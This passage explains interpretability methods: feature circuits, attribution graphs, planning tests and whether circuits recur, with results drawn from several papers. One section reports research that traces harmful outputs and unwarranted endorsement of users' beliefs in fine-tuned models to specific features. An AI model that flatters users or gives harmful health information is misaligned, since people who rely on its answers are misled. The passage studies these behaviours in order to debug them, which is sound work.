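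If every component only added its share to the margin, the two scores would always sum to 1 and completeness would add no information. Completeness is informative when components can replace one another. But both scores can fail to reveal missing features that have opposite effects. A circuit that omits one feature adding 0.7 to the margin and another subtracting 0.7 could score perfectly on both, although either feature could determine the answer when the margin is small.

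Removing the circuit should also damage this decision more than unrelated tasks, a property called specificity. Otherwise the circuit may consist of parts the model needs for reading any prompt. The connections between features need evidence too. If the policy feature is supposed to activate the feature for accepting, changing the policy feature should change the accepting feature.

### Estimating every feature's effect at once

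Ablating features one at a time takes a separate run for each, and a set of dictionaries for every layer of a small model can hold over 400,000 features. Marks and colleagues use gradients to estimate all the effects together:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, so that the right answer changes.
2. Treat every feature at every token position as a node, and treat each autoencoder's error as a node as well.
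3. Run both prompts and record the activations.
4. Compute the gradient of the margin on the original prompt, meaning how fast the margin changes as each activation changes.
5. Multiply each gradient by the difference in activation between the two prompts.
6. Average over all pairs and keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold, whether positive or negative.
7. Estimate the effect of each connection in a similar way, and discard the weak ones.

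With $f_i$ for a feature's activation on the original prompt and $f_i'$ for its activation on the other, the score in step 5 is

$$\hat{T}_i = \frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\,(f_i' - f_i)$$

Marks and colleagues call the quantity that this estimates an indirect effect, but it is what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect.

Suppose the paired prompt adds a price rise, so that the model declines. A feature has an activation of 6.0 on the original prompt and 0.4 on the paired one, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the margin. Its score is 0.3 × (0.4 − 6.0) = −1.68, so setting it to 0.4 on the original prompt should lower the margin by about 1.7. A feature that detects the word "accept" has the same activation on both prompts, so its score is zero whatever its gradient. Pairing therefore filters out features that only record what the two prompts have in common, which a ranking by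 promoted tokens can't do. When no paired prompt is available, Marks and colleagues compare each activation with zero instead, which doesn't filter out these features.

As with Query Lens, the estimate can be badly wrong for large changes. Suppose a feature adds one logit per unit up to an activation of 2 and nothing beyond that. At an activation of 6.0, the gradient and the score are both zero, although removing the feature would lower the logit by 2. The integrated version averages the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two activations. Four of those points lie below 2, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is −2.4, much closer to the true −2. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most nodes but too small in the earliest layers, so they used the integrated one.

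### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

They tested the method on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". The paired prompt changed only whether the subject was singular or plural. On new sentences, 100 nodes accounted for most of the margin in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and 500 nodes did in Gemma-2-2B. Removing just a few nodes left the models unable to choose the verb, even with all the error nodes in place.

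These scores leave out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit. The scores therefore support the later part of the route better than the part that begins with the prompt. The error nodes also matter, because performance fell severely when Marks and colleagues removed those in the residual stream.

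Raising the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma made the circuits small enough to label by hand. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the margin.

In those diagrams, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the clause after it begins and ends. Information about number reaches the verb by two routes. In one, the features for the subject's number directly support matching verb forms. In the other, the model carries the number to the end of the clause and then passes it to the features that promote "has" or "have". A search for features that promote "has" would probably find only the last step.

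The original comparison strongly favoured features over neurons. Explaining half of the margin took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier work should have measured neurons inside the MLP rather than at its output. Measuring them inside made circuits in Llama-3.1-8B about a hundred times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed while computing the gradient. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the same agreement tasks. Neuron circuits also have no error nodes. The case for sparse autoencoder features therefore depends more on whether people can interpret them than on how few a circuit needs.

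### Prompt features that drive a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to change how a classifier makes its decision. They trained classifiers on the internal vectors of Pythia and Gemma to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by using either profession or gender.

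Marks and colleagues found a circuit for each classifier, with 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. A person looked at the text that activated each feature and at the feature's effect on the model's output tokens, then judged whether it was relevant to profession. The person rejected 55 features for Pythia and 43 for Gemma, including some that promoted words associated with women. Marks and colleagues then set the rejected features to zero and tested each classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answers matched the gender of the professor or nurse, where 50% is ideal.

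| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Rejected features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Rejected features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

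The retraining used the same biased data as before, but without the rejected features the classifier could no longer rely on gender.

This is about the clearest evidence that a feature can record what the text says and still drive the decision. The rejected features responded to signs of gender in the biographies, and the original classifiers depended on them. Removing the same number of features at random changed almost nothing, so the effect depended on which features were removed. The result applies to a classifier trained on top of the model, though, and a model's own choice between two words may depend on its features differently.

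### Graphs from input words to output words

Attribution graphs make the connections easier to trace by replacing parts of the model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. The researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLPs to form a replacement model, where they can trace each step of the computation on a given prompt.

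A graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making such graphs, computes the direct effect of each token, feature and error on every other feature and on the output. For a feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, the strength of the connection is essentially

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\,(R\,d_s)\cdot e_t$$

where $R$ describes how the residual stream and the attention heads carry the decoder direction $d_s$ to the place where $t$ reads it. All the incoming connections, plus a constant, add up to the input of feature $t$. Replacing $e_t$ with the difference between the output directions of "accept" and "decline" gives the feature's connection to the margin. "Direct" has a broader meaning here than before, because it includes what attention heads carry from earlier positions, as long as no other feature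 intervenes.

The graph shows separately what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. A feature with strong connections from the word "accept" and none to the margin only detects the word. A feature with a strong connection to the margin helps produce the answer, and its incoming connections show whether the policy, the price or the word "accept" in the question activates it. Negative connections also matter, as with the gate features that suppress reports of an injected thought.

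The graph keeps this arithmetic simple by holding each head's attention pattern fixed. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, an earlier paper, similarly used sparse autoencoders and transcoders to compute each node's effect without a gradient approximation. But holding the pattern fixed can hide how the model made its decision. Suppose an attention head copies "accept" from the question when the price is unchanged and "decline" when it has risen. A graph for the unchanged price would show a connection from "accept" to the answer, and perhaps none from the price, because the graph doesn't explain why the head attended to "accept". The model would then seem to be only repeating a word from the prompt, although the price had determined which word.

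The replacement model also differs from the original. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small with 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59%, presumably the share of tokens on which the replacement model and GPT-2 make the same top prediction. To explain a particular prompt, researchers therefore use a local version that adds back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses. This version gives the same answer as the original model, but the added parts appear in the graph as error nodes, with no explanation of what they represent.

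Goodfire's researchers studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. One layer-8 feature had the strongest connection to the output "18". It promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would support "62" even after "1790", where 62 is too small. On a single prompt, this feature could easily be mistaken for one that represents "later than the starting year". Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted numbers from 10 to about 30. GPT-2 may combine many narrow features of this kind. The researchers had picked the features from the graph for 1711 alone, and saw the difference only by running about a hundred other starting years.

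### From differences in activation to attribution

Researchers at OpenAI had a similar problem explaining harmful behaviour. They had been comparing a model before and after a problematic round of training, choosing the features whose activations changed most, and then steering with each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that a feature whose activation changes a lot does not necessarily cause the behaviour. The method also requires two closely related models, only one of which behaves badly.

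They therefore switched to attribution within a single model. For a prompt that sometimes leads to good replies and sometimes to bad ones, they collected one of each and computed

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t-\bar{x})\cdot d_i\big)$$

for each feature $i$ and prompt token $t$. Here $x_t$ is the internal vector, $\bar{x}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the reply is more probable. A positive score means that the feature's direction makes the reply more likely. They averaged the scores over the prompt and subtracted the score for the good reply from the score for the bad one.

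Both replies follow the same prompt, so $x_t$ is the same for both and only the gradients differ. A feature therefore can't score high just because it detects words in the bad reply. A feature that records part of the prompt can still score high, but only if that part makes the bad reply more likely relative to the good one. However, the formula leaves out the encoder, so even an inactive feature can score high because the vector points partly along its decoder direction.

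Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, which had also become harmful in other ways, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first and 148 for the second. For each model, they selected the 100 features with the highest attribution differences and, for comparison, the 100 whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one. They steered with every feature and had GPT-5 grade the replies. In both cases, more of the features selected by attribution could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

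The same feature came first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it increased harmful behaviour by 53% and unwarranted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. Its top tokens under the logit lens included "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", but the texts that activated it most were long political arguments. The steered replies were aggressive and inflammatory, so part of the effect may come only from more extreme wording, which a grader could count as harmful. Still, the attribution result came from replies the model produced without steering, so it is separate evidence that the feature's direction contributed to those replies.

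### Planning for a word that comes later

Studies of planning also look for features that promote a word, but one that the model writes several tokens later. In the best-known example, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the new line ended in "habit".

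Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this into a general test that uses the logit lens as only one of several steps:

1. Find a circuit for the next token that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction.
2. Within it, keep the features whose top tokens under the logit lens include a word that the model will write later.
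3. Subtract those features' directions at an earlier position and let the model write the rest again.
4. Count the features as planning if this changes the next token, changes at least one token before the later word, and removes that word from the text.

If a feature promotes the later word but matters only just before the model writes it, they call this improvisation. They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, whose circuits had 20,000 to 30,000 nodes. In a poem similar to Claude's, the model completed the line with "habit", but they count this as improvisation because the features that promoted the word had an effect only at the end. Of 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

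Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the later word is already in the prompt, labeling them "can't say", because the feature might only be attending to the word there. This rule would exclude any question that contains "accept or decline". The test also couldn't show planning in a one-word answer, because there are no tokens in between to change.

One of their planning examples looks doubtful. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, and the correct formula contains a "2". They trace the plan for "2" back to a layer-0 feature on the word "find", near the start of the prompt. But "find" comes before the words "tetrahedral number", so the vector at that position can't depend on which number the task is about. Suppressing the feature did make the model write a different, incorrect program, which satisfies the criteria, but a more likely explanation is that the intervention disturbed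 how the model read the task. The criteria don't require a comparison with random directions, which would help detect such cases.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce the rhyming result on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with published cross-layer transcoders. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and added a feature for a different rhyme, at each token position in turn. In one Gemma example, the probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457. The last position had the largest effect in 70% of the 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme.

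Jacopin first called this position the planning site. A July 2026 revision calls it a commitment site, because further experiments showed that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models. This difference from Claude matters because the prompt ends just before the rhyming word, so the added feature may have only a direct effect on that word. The strongest result with the larger of the two Gemma dictionaries, a 52.2% probability for "black", came from the last layer, where only a direct effect is possible. By the standard of Nainani and colleagues, an effect that appears only just before the word would count as improvisation.

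Jacopin also measured which attention heads changed in response to the intervention, and found the largest change in one head in layer 21 of Gemma. Attribution graphs leave out such changes, but his detailed figures for Gemma come from only one prompt per dictionary. They show that the intervention affected the head, but they don't show that the rhyme depends on it. The two small models therefore provide little evidence of planning ahead, though this doesn't count against the result for Claude. Jacopin also cites work from 2026 that reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argues that planning emerges as models get larger.

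### Whether the same circuit appears again

A circuit for a task should contain mostly the same parts from one prompt to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the highest-scoring tenth of the units as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They then measured what share of a prompt's circuit, on average, also belongs to the task's circuit.

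The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy lost on that task when the other tasks' circuits are removed. The table gives the averages for Gemma-2-2B, with the gap as a share of the original accuracy.

| Units in the circuit | Share that recurs across prompts | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100% | −0.2% |
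| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Large components recur because nearly every task needs them, so their circuits reveal little about any particular task. Features are more specific, but only partly, and less than a fifth of a typical prompt's circuit recurs. On addition and the three multiple-choice tasks, removing the task's own feature circuit eliminated 55% to 100% of the original accuracy, but removing another task's circuit still eliminated 26% to 31%. Dictionaries four times as large didn't make the features recur more often on the three tasks tested.

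The prompts with two names are the most relevant to features that promote an answer. The researchers found 256 features that recurred across these prompts, but removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. When they removed each prompt's own top tenth of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence pattern, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

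The first half of this conclusion fits the evidence well, although removing the shared features might have reduced the margin without changing any answer. The second half is less certain because the top tenth for one prompt is roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features. Removing that many could do general damage, so the comparison with 256 features is uneven.

Low overlap also doesn't establish that the model solves each prompt in its own way. A prompt with the answer "Mary" and one with the answer "Sid" could use the same mechanism with a different feature for each name, like the features Munigety found in GPT-2. This explanation works less well for the science questions, where the answer is always one of four letters. Only 2% to 5% of a prompt's feature circuit recurred there, although this may be partly because the questions require different knowledge.

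The scoring method also affects which components are included in a circuit. Averaged over five models, circuits of attention heads and MLPs found with integrated gradients and with RelP for the same task shared only 23% of the components in either circuit. Circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks shared 56%.

These results weaken the idea that a model uses a single feature circuit for every instance of a task. They count less against a circuit for one prompt, or for a narrow set of prompts with the same two answers, as in the agreement experiments. For the supplier's offer, one could find a circuit on half of the prompts and test its faithfulness, completeness and specificity on the other half, which would use new wordings and new reasons to decline. If the features that promote "accept" recur but the earlier ones change with each reason, the model has a shared way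 of writing the answer across prompts, and calling the whole set of features one decision circuit would be hard to justify.
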